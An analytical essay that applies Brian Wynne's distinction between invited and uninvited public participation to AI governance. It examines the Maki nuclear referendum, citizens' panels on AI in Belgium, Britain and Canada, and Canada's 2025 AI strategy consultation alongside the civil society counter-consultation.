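# Brian Wynne's distinction between invited and uninvited public participation, applied to AI governance

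## Wynne's 2007 argument about invited and uninvited participation

Invited and uninvited participation are terms from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape each other. Invited participation is public involvement that is connected to policy-making institutions and has an agenda set in advance, as when a ministry commissions a citizens' panel or asks for written comments on a draft. Uninvited participation is public involvement that people organise independently of those institutions, around issues they define themselves, such as a protest camp, a boycott or a poll run by residents.

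In *Public Participation in Science and Technology*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (2007) distinguished invited from uninvited public participation. He argued that institutions that invite the public to participate nearly always bring their own framing, and that people who participate uninvited are usually disputing that framing. Framing here means deciding what an issue is about, and so which questions, answers and kinds of knowledge count. The essay is about nuclear power, crops and medicine, not AI, but AI policy now has both invited participation, such as citizens' panels and government consultations, and uninvited participation, such as protest groups.

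The essay appeared at a time of confidence in public participation. Officials and scientists had long believed that people opposed new technology because they didn't understand it, a view STS scholars call the deficit model. By 2000, when a House of Lords committee reported on science and society, discussion in Britain had shifted to two-way engagement. Wynne thought that much of this engagement left the old assumption in place, and that STS researchers were helping to sustain it.

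Wynne made the argument in a review of three papers from the first issue of an East Asian STS journal. Levidow surveyed the European controversy over genetically modified (GM) crops between 1994 and 2003. Juraku, Suzuki and Sakura studied a dispute over a nuclear power plant in Japan. Chen and Deng studied two consensus conferences in Taiwan, on surrogate motherhood and prenatal testing. In a consensus conference, a panel of lay people questions experts and then writes a joint report. Wynne liked parts of all three papers but complained that none of them examined the difference between people an institution had invited to participate and people who took part uninvited.

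### The category mistake

Wynne argues that the phrase "public participation in science" involves a category mistake, the error of putting a thing in a class where it doesn't belong. A dispute over a reactor involves science, but people may be arguing about something else. Calling the whole dispute a scientific issue treats it as a question on which scientists know what a good answer looks like and everyone else is an amateur.

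In Wynne's examples of such concerns, people complain that scientists exaggerate how far they can predict and control things, or that nobody can hold the direction of research to account. These complaints relate to the science, but the people making them mostly don't dispute the experts' statements about risk, and don't claim to be experts themselves.

Wynne takes one example from Levidow, a Royal Society meeting in London on GM crops. Citizens and environmental groups could question the scientists on technical points. But the scientists had also made political statements, such as claims about the benefits the crops would bring. When audience members tried to challenge those statements, the organisers stopped them because the challenges were "not scientific". Wynne attributes this to habit rather than scheming.

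A footnote gives a more telling example. When the European Union assessed the environmental risk of a new GM crop, officials left out "coexistence", meaning whether modified material would contaminate other crops and foods, and classed it as a matter of implementation. Contamination is plainly an environmental risk, but nobody could then use it as a reason to refuse the crop, and officials didn't have to win an argument to exclude it.

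Wynne concedes that the line between a technical issue and a public issue with technical parts may never be entirely clear. He objects that institutions constantly cross it without admitting that they do.

### What comes with an invitation

Wynne argues that if citizens need an invitation before they can participate, someone has already judged that they aren't public actors in their own right. He says that this idea "has already sold the pass", an old idiom for giving up a position before the fight. His criticism is partly aimed at academics. A team of researchers who evaluated *GM Nation?*, the British government's formal public debate on GM crops in 2003, assumed that an engagement process has a sponsor, and that the sponsor may count as its owner. On that view, a campaign without a sponsor isn't participation.

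The organiser who invites the public to take part also determines which issues are salient, by choosing the topic, the experts and the form of the answers. Each choice carries what Wynne calls an implicit politics. For example, a panel set up to weigh the risks of a crop has no obvious way to address a member's question about who asked for the crop. Wynne adds that institutions often restate such a concern in less challenging terms and then announce that they have dealt with it, which may be worse than ignoring it.

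Invited participation also comes late. Companies, funders and ministries decide what to research and build years before anyone convenes a panel, and nobody asks whether those decisions represent the population. Wynne finds it odd that organisers worry so much about whether forty panellists are a fair sample when the innovation under discussion came out of a process that was "not remotely representative". By the time the public is consulted, the alternatives that nobody funded don't exist, so it is hard even to discuss them.

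Wynne wants an open appraisal of the risks, promised benefits and alternatives before any major innovation goes ahead, and admits that this would take time and money and might threaten existing investments. Public pressure through both invited and uninvited participation can help to force such an appraisal, so the essay does not argue for abolishing invited participation. Citizens can ask searching questions of experts who have worked-out visions of future farming or energy, though the essay does not assume that citizens have such visions themselves. Wynne has never heard anyone propose democratic involvement in working out how cells splice genes, and calls the suggestion a red herring.

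Wynne presents uninvited participation as the response to all this. It "usually" arises, he writes, when experts have intervened in people's lives and misdescribed their concerns, and it "usually" contests the assumptions that the invited process left unspoken. Invited involvement "nearly always" imposes a frame. These hedges matter because they make the argument a claim about frequency, which evidence can count against. One consultation that let its participants rewrite the question wouldn't refute it, but a long run of them would.

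Wynne characterises invited participation as having both a link to policy-making and a preordained agenda, so the claim that invited exercises have preordained agendas is true by definition. His other claims, that the agenda carries political commitments and that participants seldom get round it, could turn out to be false.

One of the companion papers complicates a strong reading of that last point. Chen and Deng (2007), in *Interaction between Citizens and Experts in Public Deliberation*, found that the Taiwanese panellists learned a good deal of science and changed their attitudes, and that they credited the expert lectures above all. That seems to fit the deficit model. But the panellists also spotted biases and personal preferences in talks that the experts presented as objective, and raised worthwhile points that the experts had not. Wynne replies that this can't tell us which concerns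 never came up. That is true, but the findings do suggest that a frame doesn't fully limit what participants notice and raise.

### Two kinds of qualification

Wynne distinguishes two qualifications that could entitle an ordinary person to a say. One is the qualification to join expert technical debate, which most people lack and know they lack. The other is the qualification to help settle public issues that involve expertise, such as whether a promised benefit is plausible, what else the research money could have funded, and which concerns deserve attention first. Technical knowledge should inform these judgements where it is relevant, but they involve more than technical knowledge.

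Here Wynne was answering Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science who had asked how far participation in technical decisions should extend beyond accredited scientists. They answered, roughly, that it should extend as far as real expertise does, including expertise gained through experience. Wynne thought that they had mistaken the first qualification for the whole subject, and had treated science as the source of the only public meanings worth considering. Wynne also claimed to have been misread, by them and others, as a romantic who believed that lay people know as much as specialists. Wynne (2008), replying to a critic named Durant who had examined at least thirteen of Wynne's publications, complained of "important misconceptions" that Durant shared with Collins and Evans.

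Much of this disagreement arises because the two parties are answering different questions. One can believe that only engineers should judge a reactor's cooling system and also that any resident may ask whether the town needs a reactor. The real conflict is over who decides which questions are technical and which are public. If experts alone decide, they can make the second qualification meaningless, as the European officials did with contamination. The first qualification no longer protects anything if anyone may declare any question public. Wynne suggests that publics and experts should deliberate openly about how to sort the questions. He doesn't say in the essay what happens when they fail to agree.

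Survey evidence on this point is mixed. *Dis-inviting the Unruly Public* (de Saille, 2015) cites a 2013 Eurobarometer poll in which 66% of Europeans thought publicly funded scientists the best qualified to explain the impact of science on society. Only 4% said the same of politicians, and 49% thought that government officials paid little or no responsible attention to such impacts. De Saille, who calls the Eurobarometer a problematic instrument, concludes that people's unease is less about science than about how politicians govern it. That conclusion fits Wynne's argument well. The respondents' preference for scientists fits it less well, because the social effects of technology are among the matters on which Wynne says citizens need no special qualification.

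### The nuclear plant at Maki

Wynne's best example of uninvited participation comes from Maki, a coastal town of about 30,000 people in Niigata prefecture, Japan. Juraku, Suzuki and Sakura (2007) studied the town in *Social Decision-Making Processes in Local Contexts* and proposed the term "relevant marginal actor" to help identify who plays a critical part when a community frames and reframes a technological dispute.

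The dispute lasted more than thirty years. Tohoku Electric, the regional power company, began buying land at Maki in 1965 under the pretence of building a health resort, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Abandoned plans for Suzu and Maki Nuclear Power Plants*, an account from the anti-nuclear side. A newspaper revealed the real plan in 1969. The national government adopted the project in 1981, and the company applied in 1982 for permission to build. The safety screening stopped because the company couldn't acquire a piece of land on the site that opponents collectively owned.

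Even so, most people in Maki kept quiet. Yamamuro (1998), in *Expressing the Opinion on a Controversial Issue*, explains that taking a side in public meant straining *shigarami*, the residents' word for their ties with relatives, neighbours and employers. To get round this, a group of residents formed an Association for Implementing the Referendum and ran their own poll with anonymous ballots, so people could vote without anyone at work finding out how. The group also refused the label "anti-nuclear" and insisted that they only wanted the town to decide.

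In 1995 the mayor, who supported the plant, tried to sell the company some town land. Women went on hunger strike in the entrance of the town hall, workers staged a sit-in outside the assembly chamber, and the council had to call off its meeting. Supporters of the plant held the majority on the council, but it then passed an ordinance for an official referendum because one of them mistakenly voted for it, as the Los Angeles Times' *In Historic Vote, Japanese Town Rejects Nuclear Plant* reported in 1996. The referendum campaigners also got one of their own elected mayor.

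The alliance in favour of the plant offered voters trips to a working nuclear facility, with a French lunch, and spent more on a single rally (about $47,000) than the main opposition group said it had spent altogether. On 4 August 1996 the town voted no, by 12,478 to 7,904 according to The Irish Times' *Town votes no to nuclear plant*. Turnout was 88%. The vote was not binding, but the new mayor acted on it, and in 1999 he sold the disputed town land to members of the referendum group without asking the council. Supporters of the plant sued and lost in three courts, finally in the Supreme Court on 18 December 2003. Six days later Tohoku Electric gave up the project.

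For Wynne, this case shows citizens mobilising around their own concerns and with their own resources, and calling what they did "participation in science and technology" would accept the engineers' view of the dispute. His description is accurate, but how much the residents caused the company's withdrawal is a little less certain. By 2003 growth in electricity demand had slowed and the market was opening to competition, and even Nuke Info Tokyo called the court ruling a good excuse for the company to withdraw. Still, without thirty years of delay the plant would already have been running, so the residents can claim a large share of the credit for stopping it.

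Maki is also a success, and a theory of uninvited participation has to account for failures too. Rokkasho, a village further north, accepted nuclear facilities. A local campaigner there told the Los Angeles Times that many activists had given up after police broke up their protests and local leaders turned them away. Average income in the village had meanwhile risen from $18,700 to $28,000.

### Where the two forms run together

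The Maki case shows that the two categories can overlap. The residents' poll was uninvited. The official referendum followed a town ordinance and affected policy, but its question came from the residents. Wynne's definition of invited participation combines a link to institutions with an agenda that institutions set, and the referendum had only the first. The association had also become an inviter, since it chose the question, drew up the ballot and asked the rest of the town to answer yes or no.

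The mixing can also go the other way, when an institution takes over what citizens began. *Silencing the Voices in Tokyo's First Ever Local Referendum* (Burgess, 2015) describes how residents of Kodaira, in western Tokyo, gathered 7,183 valid signatures, more than twice what they needed, for a vote on whether to review a fifty-year-old road plan. The local assembly agreed, but a month before polling day it added the condition that officials would not open the ballots if fewer than half the electorate voted. Turnout was 35%, about the same as in the mayor's election that spring, and the ballots were still sealed when Burgess wrote.

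De Saille calls people in this position the *disinvited*, a third category alongside the invited and the uninvited. An institution appears to welcome them until they say something it didn't expect. The idea builds on a 2013 paper by Ian Welsh and Wynne, which described a paradox in British policy. Officials were making more efforts to include the public while treating protesters as anti-scientific and a threat to economic progress, and tightening control over them. The methods of disinviting people can be quite mild. Organisers vet the questions, screen out anyone with a prior opinion as biased, or ask for responses in technical language. They also tend to invite bodies with a budget and a spokesperson, which leaves out loose networks and street movements. Some people push back from inside, for instance by using the open-ended box on an official survey to attack the survey's assumptions.

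De Saille's own fieldwork gives this only limited support. It was preliminary and covered one British activist group whose members had read STS and used it in their arguments, so they unsurprisingly talked like STS scholars. One finding seems likely to apply more widely. Members who had managed to submit responses to official consultations were just as sceptical as those who had been discouraged from trying, because they thought officials treated the consultations as a formality.

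A more radical revision would drop the two categories. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) treat participation as something people make in practice. In their view, the public, the issue and the format take shape together, so one has to look at how an exercise came about before classifying it. They also observe that attempts to widen participation have had some successes but have often struggled to make science and technology more just or more responsive. This approach accounts better for Maki, but it loses some of the critical force of Wynne's version, which at least helps predict where trouble will arise.

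Organisations may find it hard to work in both ways at once. *Accountability or 'Good Decisions'?*, a study of civil society groups in biotechnology regulation, found signs that deliberating inside an institution makes it harder for a group to attack that institution's decisions in public, and that acting as a public watchdog makes it harder to improve decisions from within.

Another objection is that uninvited groups can be undemocratic. Critics called the Maki vote selfish because one small town had put its own worries first when nuclear power supplied 28% of Japan's energy and the government wanted 42% by 2010. The mayor had then bypassed the elected council to sell public land. The defence is strong here, since 54% of all eligible residents had voted against the plant, the town re-elected the mayor and the courts upheld the sale. But many campaigns have no such mandate and represent only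 the people who had the time and anger to join. Wynne's second qualification still covers them, but it qualifies them to be involved, not to get their way. Wynne also says little in the essay about how to choose between uninvited groups that want opposite things.

### Four questions to put to a case

Real cases mix invited and uninvited participation, so classifying a case as one or the other is of little use on its own. Wynne's argument is more useful as a set of questions to ask about both protests and government panels.

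1. Who set the question? At Maki the company and the government had been asking how to get a plant built. The residents asked whether to have one.
2. Whom did the organisers admit, and on what terms? This covers experts as well as the public, and people whom the organisers turned away for being too committed.
3. Which answers were possible? The hardest test is whether participants could say "do not build it" and have that count as an answer, or whether they could only attach conditions to something already on its way.
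4. What did the output change? A polite official reply is not a change, and neither is a summary that turns an objection into a request for better information. Timing matters here as well. The Maki vote took seven years to stop the plant, and anyone who had checked the week after would have found ministers and power companies promising to work harder at gaining "the people's understanding".

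## Citizens' assemblies and panels on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lottery (sortition), who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A panel is a smaller version. Organisers usually adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the population. Assemblies and panels are a fair test of Wynne's argument about framing because they are carefully run forms of invited participation. If an agenda set in advance still confines people who have several days and experts to question, it probably confines people who fill in a ministry's online consultation form even more.

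### What a lottery can do

One argument for assemblies is that choosing members by lottery can bring in a wider range of people than most protest movements do. Most people will never join a campaign about AI or answer a government's call for comments, and those who do often have strong views already. For a Belgian panel in 2024, the organisers wrote to 16,200 people and sent half the letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. They paid each member 320 euros and arranged childcare. Some members had no experience of AI, and only three of the 60 dropped out, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

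Members also get time and evidence. Hayes and Linley-Mota (2026), who led a series of youth assemblies in Canada, argue in their report *Gen(Z)AI* that written submissions and stakeholder meetings collect people's opinions without giving them the context to form better ones. This matters for AI because many people know little about what companies are building, a complaint the Belgian members made. Unlike representatives of a company or trade union, members chosen by lottery have no organisation's position to defend.

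Some assemblies also have a real role in policymaking. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) describes the permanent assembly in Paris, whose members draft policy with legislators.

Choosing members by lottery only partly corrects for differences in who volunteers. About 7% of the Belgians invited by letter signed up, and people with no more than a lower secondary education filled ten places, when the organisers had wanted about thirteen. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone outside an assembly is expected to defer to a few people they never chose. Petit and Oleart (2026) take up this point in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. Wynne objects instead that someone other than the members still decides what they will discuss.

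### A panel that no government asked for

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit behind closed doors. A separate series of events, the AI Fringe, was meant to widen the conversation but mostly brought in businesses and non-profits, according to Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024). Connected by Data, a group that wants communities to have more say over data, set up the People's Panel on AI to bring in the public. The panel's supporters included the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) by Hopkins Van Mil, which facilitated the panel.

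The panel took six weeks from design to delivery. The Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, recruited 11 people from across England, with extra retirees because they were free at short notice. Over four days they went to Fringe events, questioned experts and deliberated. Their broad brief was to give a verdict on AI and make recommendations to government, industry, academics and civil society. But much of what they heard depended on the Fringe's programme, and the panel relied on the Fringe's budget and set-up. Connected by Data (2024) noted that a director of Milltown Partners, the firm that ran the Fringe, also sat on the panel's advisory group.

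*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the members' seven recommendations. They wanted a global governing body that included citizens, a British system with citizens "at the heart of decision making", and training for workers, perhaps funded by employers. They also wanted more public education, inclusive collaboration, transparency from everyone involved, and a continuing national conversation in which the panel would carry on. Several of these recommendations concern who gets to decide about AI, a question nobody had explicitly asked the members. When they reviewed the week's events, they said they had wanted to hear more about the climate, the harms AI was already causing and technologists' power. Like the Taiwanese panellists whom Chen and Deng studied, they looked beyond the programme they had been given.

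TechUK (a trade association), Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google and others replied at the closing presentation. TechUK's deputy chief executive congratulated the members and said that "we haven't heard enough from the people". Members were later invited to other events, including a TechUK summit. In March 2024 Connected by Data reported that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. This is hard to check, and Open Future found it hard to imagine such exercises having a direct political impact.

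The panel doesn't fit the definition of invited participation well. Its members were invited to a process with a host, a timetable and a facilitator, but the panel had no formal link to policy-making, so to a minister it was almost as uninvited as a demonstration. Because the panel wasn't set up at the government's request, the government couldn't narrow the question and had no obligation to respond.

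### Four topics chosen in advance

Canada's Gen(Z)AI project had closer links to government and a tighter agenda. Research centres at McGill University and Simon Fraser University ran it with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Hayes and Linley-Mota name the Waltons Trust, the Ronald S. Roadburg Foundation and the research organisation CIFAR as funders. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 100 people aged 17 to 23, selected by lottery, took part in three-day forums in four cities, with one day online and two in person.

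The organisers assigned chatbots to Toronto, information integrity to Montreal, data privacy to Vancouver and age assurance (checking how old users are) to Halifax. Within these topics, participants had a good deal of freedom. They mapped their own values and worries, wrote statements of the problem, and then drafted recommendations, which needed 90% support. They asked for an independent body to enforce AI safety standards, labels on AI-generated content, privacy by default and limits on addictive chatbot design.

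Participants in Halifax were free to criticise age checks. They said that the checks can endanger privacy, and that keeping young people off mainstream platforms may push them to more dangerous ones. They still recommended a national age-verification system for generative AI, using anonymous digital tokens. That may have been their considered judgement, but a forum on age assurance was always more likely to suggest improving age checks than to reject them altogether.

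To test their own agenda, the organisers put the recommendations online, where 4,364 people voted or commented, and asked after each forum whether other AI topics deserved more attention. The *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums* covers the answers in a section called "The Missing Agenda". Of 720 comments, 28% were about AI's environmental impact, 16% about jobs and 10% about art and copyright, none of which had a forum.

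This is good evidence that the four topics left out things people cared about. It can't show that the omitted topics mattered more, because the commenters had chosen to take part and were asked specifically for other topics. Large majorities also supported the forums' recommendations. Still, an agenda for young people and AI that left out jobs would be hard to defend.

On 30 April 2026, participants gave their recommendations to two ministers, Evan Solomon and Marc Miller (SFU News, *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety and online harms*, 2026). A senator who had sponsored the event praised them in the chamber the same day. On 4 June, the government launched a national AI strategy, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described as built on "extensive national consultations" with students, among others. A bill followed on 10 June. It would create a new regulator and require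 chatbot companies to act responsibly (Karadeglija, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, 2026).

The bill overlaps with what the forum participants wanted, but that is weak evidence of influence. Six weeks is very little time to draft a law, and an earlier online harms bill had died in Parliament in January 2025, before the forums existed. The Halifax participants had also warned about the risks of shutting young people out, but according to Reuters' *Canada introduces legislation to ban social media for children under 16* (2026), the bill would bar children under 16 from social media, with exemptions for platforms that meet safety standards.

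### Belgium's panel on AI

In Belgium the government itself invited public participation. The foreign ministry organised the 2024 panel during the country's six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, chose AI as the theme and brought in consultancies to help run it. The 60 members met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. Their task was to say how they saw AI developing further in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years.

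The organisers had thought about framing. They didn't open with a lecture on AI because it would have given the panel a "framework", and they let the members choose sub-themes, such as health, work and defence. They also left out technical explanations because they saw the members' expertise as "social and human", and Wynne would have had little reason to object to that.

Petit and Oleart, who observed all three weekends, were much less impressed. They argue that the questions took the development of AI for granted, so nobody could properly contest it. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a member asked why a discussion of AI in warfare had left out Israel's use of it, a moderator interrupted and moved to the next speaker. The organisers thought members were becoming too critical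 of AI, so they changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart call this citizenwashing, meaning that an institution uses citizens to make an existing policy look democratic.

The change of experts is the most damaging detail, and it makes one of the panel's findings hard to interpret. Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have heard from too many AI enthusiasts, and it is impossible to tell which without a comparison group.

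The panel's framing affected what members said, but Petit and Oleart go too far in suggesting that the members mostly endorsed existing policy. They describe the panel's economic ideas as dominated by private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships. In their report, the members also called AI monopolies a danger to democracy, suggested a robot tax to pay for training and proposed requiring developers to get permission to use artists' work.

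The panel's timing was a bigger problem than its questions. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, on 9 December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel first met. In a statement on Press Club Brussels, the organisers acknowledged a gap between the law and the members' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment. The members asked for their "visions" to be taken seriously and for someone to follow up their work. A foreign ministry official promised to pass their work to the political level, but this didn't commit anyone there to reply.

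The AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss university, convened 40 residents in November 2025, who produced 20 proposals, according to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Exercises run by AI companies

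By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also asked the public for advice. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, a group that works on citizens' assemblies, assessed their efforts that year in a speech summarised by demnext in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. She thought them promising but limited. The companies set the agenda, often kept key questions off it and weren't bound by the results. Some exercises took place only online, drew on narrow samples or screened out people who knew nothing about AI, which defeats much of the purpose of choosing participants by lottery.

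Participants may still benefit from a forum run by a company. Barry and colleagues report that Meta's Community Forum changed some opinions and increased trust in democratic processes. But a company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave has already decided to build the chatbot. Chwalisz asked whether an exercise that a company commissions can ever count as democratic oversight of that company. It probably can't while the company is free to ignore the results.

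### How official records filter out refusal

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public bodies lose the most inconvenient objections when they record what participants say, a problem they call the legibility trap. They start from the political scientist James Scott's work on how states simplify what they govern. An agency can account only for participation it has recorded, and it sets the categories for recording it before anyone speaks. A demand not to use a system at all doesn't fit those categories, so it is lost or becomes one more preference to weigh against others, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

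Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three public-sector systems in the United States. They noted whose voice each document included, how it described the public's input and the official decision, where the public's views appeared, and which statements by community groups it left out.

Their clearest case is Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. A county document describes community engagement as "a priority" and reports six meetings. But the stakeholders the county consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families whose data went into the software don't appear as participants in any of the documents. The official documents also don't address the objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of danger.

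In Detroit, police had signed a facial recognition contract without public input. In 2020 the campaigner Tawana Petty told the city council that the technology was racially biased, and that mainly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. The council extended the contract anyway. This case supports the theory less well because Petty's demand was not left out of the documents. The main one, a local broadcaster's report, quotes her, and councillors heard the demand before voting against it.

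Oakland, in California, partly escaped the trap. Its council must approve any new surveillance technology, and can do so only after considering the advice of a privacy commission. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made the difference:

- The law contained a power to refuse before any consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The agency that wanted the technology had to justify it.
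- The agency had to account for its use every year.

Residents won these conditions by campaigning against an earlier surveillance centre. In Wynne's terms, uninvited participation had changed the rules for invited participation. The commission only partly escaped the limits of invited participation because it consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

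Three American cases can't establish a general law, and Pandey and Saxena settled differences in their coding by discussion, without reporting how often they had agreed. Gen(Z)AI also suggests that records don't have to hide refusal. Its online report asked how people would improve each recommendation. For three of the Halifax recommendations, the most common "improvement" was to ban or restrict generative AI, either for everyone or for children. Calling that an improvement is odd, and roughly what the legibility trap would predict. But the report gives the percentages, quotes the people who wanted a ban and mentions them in its summary. Canadian ministers, unlike Oakland's council, didn't have to consider such demands before going ahead.

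## Government consultations in Canada and Britain, and the campaigns that answered them

In a public consultation, a government publishes questions and anyone may send written answers. Consultations reach far more people than panels. Two recent ones on AI policy, in Canada and Britain, each drew more than 11,000 submissions. In both countries, some of the people with the most at stake believed that ministers had already made up their minds. Canadian civil society groups refused to answer the questions and set up their own consultation. British creative workers submitted objections in large numbers while also campaigning in the newspapers and Parliament.

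### Canada's thirty-day "sprint"

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, ran a "national sprint" from 1 to 31 October 2025 to gather ideas for a new AI strategy. According to the industry ministry (ISED) summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), over 11,300 participants gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. That is fewer than six answers each on average, so most participants left at least half the survey blank.

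The ministry grouped the questions under eight "pillars": research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, scaling up companies, safety and public trust, education, infrastructure, and security. Seven questions were about commercialising AI and growing AI companies, and three were about safety and trust. One asked what support would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". None asked about environmental damage, job losses or the use of artists' work, or whether the government should be promoting AI. But the questions were open-ended, so people could raise these issues anyway.

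Solomon also appointed a Task Force of experts, eventually 28 of them, who wrote 32 reports. Several ran technology companies or invested in them.

### A refusal and a rival consultation

The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published the objections in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, in October 2025. The signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian sections, YWCA Canada, women's shelters and many academics. They said thirty days was too short for groups with few staff to write anything useful, and asked for an extension to 2 February 2026. They wanted the ministry to rewrite the survey, which they thought used leading language and put business first. They also wanted a new Task Force, because the existing one lacked people who worked on human rights and civil liberties.

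The letter then described ten kinds of harm, from algorithms that underpay workers to data centres that drain local water supplies. The signatories did not deny that AI could be useful, but they asked "whether its deployment justifies the cost". They did not cite Wynne, but they disputed the government's framing much as he says uninvited participants usually do. The published questions largely support their complaint. A few mention risks, biases or ethics, but mostly to ask how Canada could make people trust AI and speed up "responsible uptake".

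The signatories declined to take part in what they called a "pseudo-consultation". Some were also tired of being asked for input. They had engaged in good faith on an earlier AI bill, after what they considered a similarly flawed consultation, and the bill had died in Parliament.

Other groups thought cooperation would work better. Another open letter, *Canada's Next Chapter in AI*, commended the government for moving quickly and asked it to include more people. Jenna Fung explains in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that OpenMedia, an internet rights group, signed the refusal but still sent ministers and the Task Force its own recommendations on 5 November. It attached a survey of 3,020 people in its network, most of whom wanted proactive rules on AI.

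The People's Consultation on AI opened on 21 January 2026. Its organisers wanted to hear about "whether–and how–AI should be adopted and governed", according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), the launch statement from ICLMG, a civil liberties coalition. People could send a basic or more expert submission, or hold a community discussion, as Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) reported. The organisers supplied guides and optional questions.

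The organisers had become inviters themselves, like the residents who ran the poll at Maki, and they too framed the issue. In their launch statement, they said the submissions would support a response to "the threats posed by AI". Someone enthusiastic about AI might have found this as unwelcoming as the signatories had found the ministry's survey. Unlike the ministry, though, the organisers had no power to turn the answers into policy.

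The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, which its organisers sent to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) describes some of the demands. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public-sector AI, and openness about the use of AI in immigration, policing and national security. The AI Ethical Futures Lab suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. A group of Vancouver parents complained that the public debate treated AI as inevitable.

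The rival consultation's 65 submissions are few compared with 11,300, although some were on behalf of organisations and twelve came from community discussions. Marita (2026), who took part in one of these discussions, skimmed some of the others and found that many raised the same issues: governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright. These issues also appear in the official summary, so the rival consultation probably did more to let people reject the premise than to raise concerns the government hadn't heard.

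### Sorting the answers with language models

The ministry used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. It reported a success rate of at least 90%, so up to about 6,500 answers could be in the wrong category. The summary does not give the number of answers that a person read. The chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company, was also on the Task Force. This made Cohere an awkward choice for a consultation that critics already thought too close to industry, though it isn't evidence that anyone skewed the results.

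The summary contains plenty of criticism. Respondents warned about overhyped generative AI, pollution, job losses, an investment bubble and companies using creative work without permission. Most of this went beyond the ministry's questions but still appeared in the summary, so the ministry's categories did not filter it out, although the legibility trap might lead one to expect that they would. But the summary almost never gives the number of people who held a view, so a reader can't tell whether five or fifty per cent of respondents were worried about the environment.

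BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, tried to supply the missing numbers in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. Its journalists searched the published responses for lists of keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% of entries and productivity in 21%. Solomon's office did not explain how the ministry had weighted the responses.

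A keyword count is a rough measure. It can't distinguish someone who wants stricter privacy law from someone who thinks privacy fears are overblown, and respondents may have repeated words from the questions. For example, one question used the word "environment" in asking about Canada's "business enabling environment". Still, harms came up almost as often as benefits, which is striking in a survey mainly about growth and adoption.

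In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa pointed out that calls for "meaningful regulation", penalties and strict rules for generative AI are scattered through the summary, but the conclusion reports a "general consensus" around certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She called this a "rather convenient consensus", close to where the government was probably heading anyway. Her criticism is mostly right, though a little overstated. The conclusion mentions strict liability laws as a security measure, and the opening list of themes includes risk-based regulation. Scassa also praised the ministry for publishing the raw responses, because outsiders could not otherwise have checked the summary.

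Michael Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* is mainly about the Task Force, though it is often read as making the same complaint. Geist ran the Task Force's 32 reports through ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the official account. In his view, the ministry had played down urgent warnings about slow procurement and scarce capital, as well as a disagreement about how fast to regulate. Some of the experts wanted less regulation than the summary implied, so an accurate account of their views might not have pleased the groups that boycotted the sprint. Geist's criticism of the official AI summary also relied on AI summaries. His statement that the government had not posted the public's responses conflicts with both Scassa's account and BetaKit's use of the data.

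### What Canada's strategy took up

ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published in June, credits the 11,000 submissions and the Task Force but never mentions the People's Consultation. Solomon wrote in the foreword that the strategy was the "pragmatic and prudent approach" Canadians had said they wanted.

Some of its contents would have pleased people who wrote to the People's Consultation. The government promised new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, work on labelling AI-generated content, and a public supercomputer. But these commitments are poor evidence that the People's Consultation influenced the government, because participants in the official consultation had asked for similar things, and Solomon had signalled rules on privacy, deepfakes and children's data before the rival submissions arrived.

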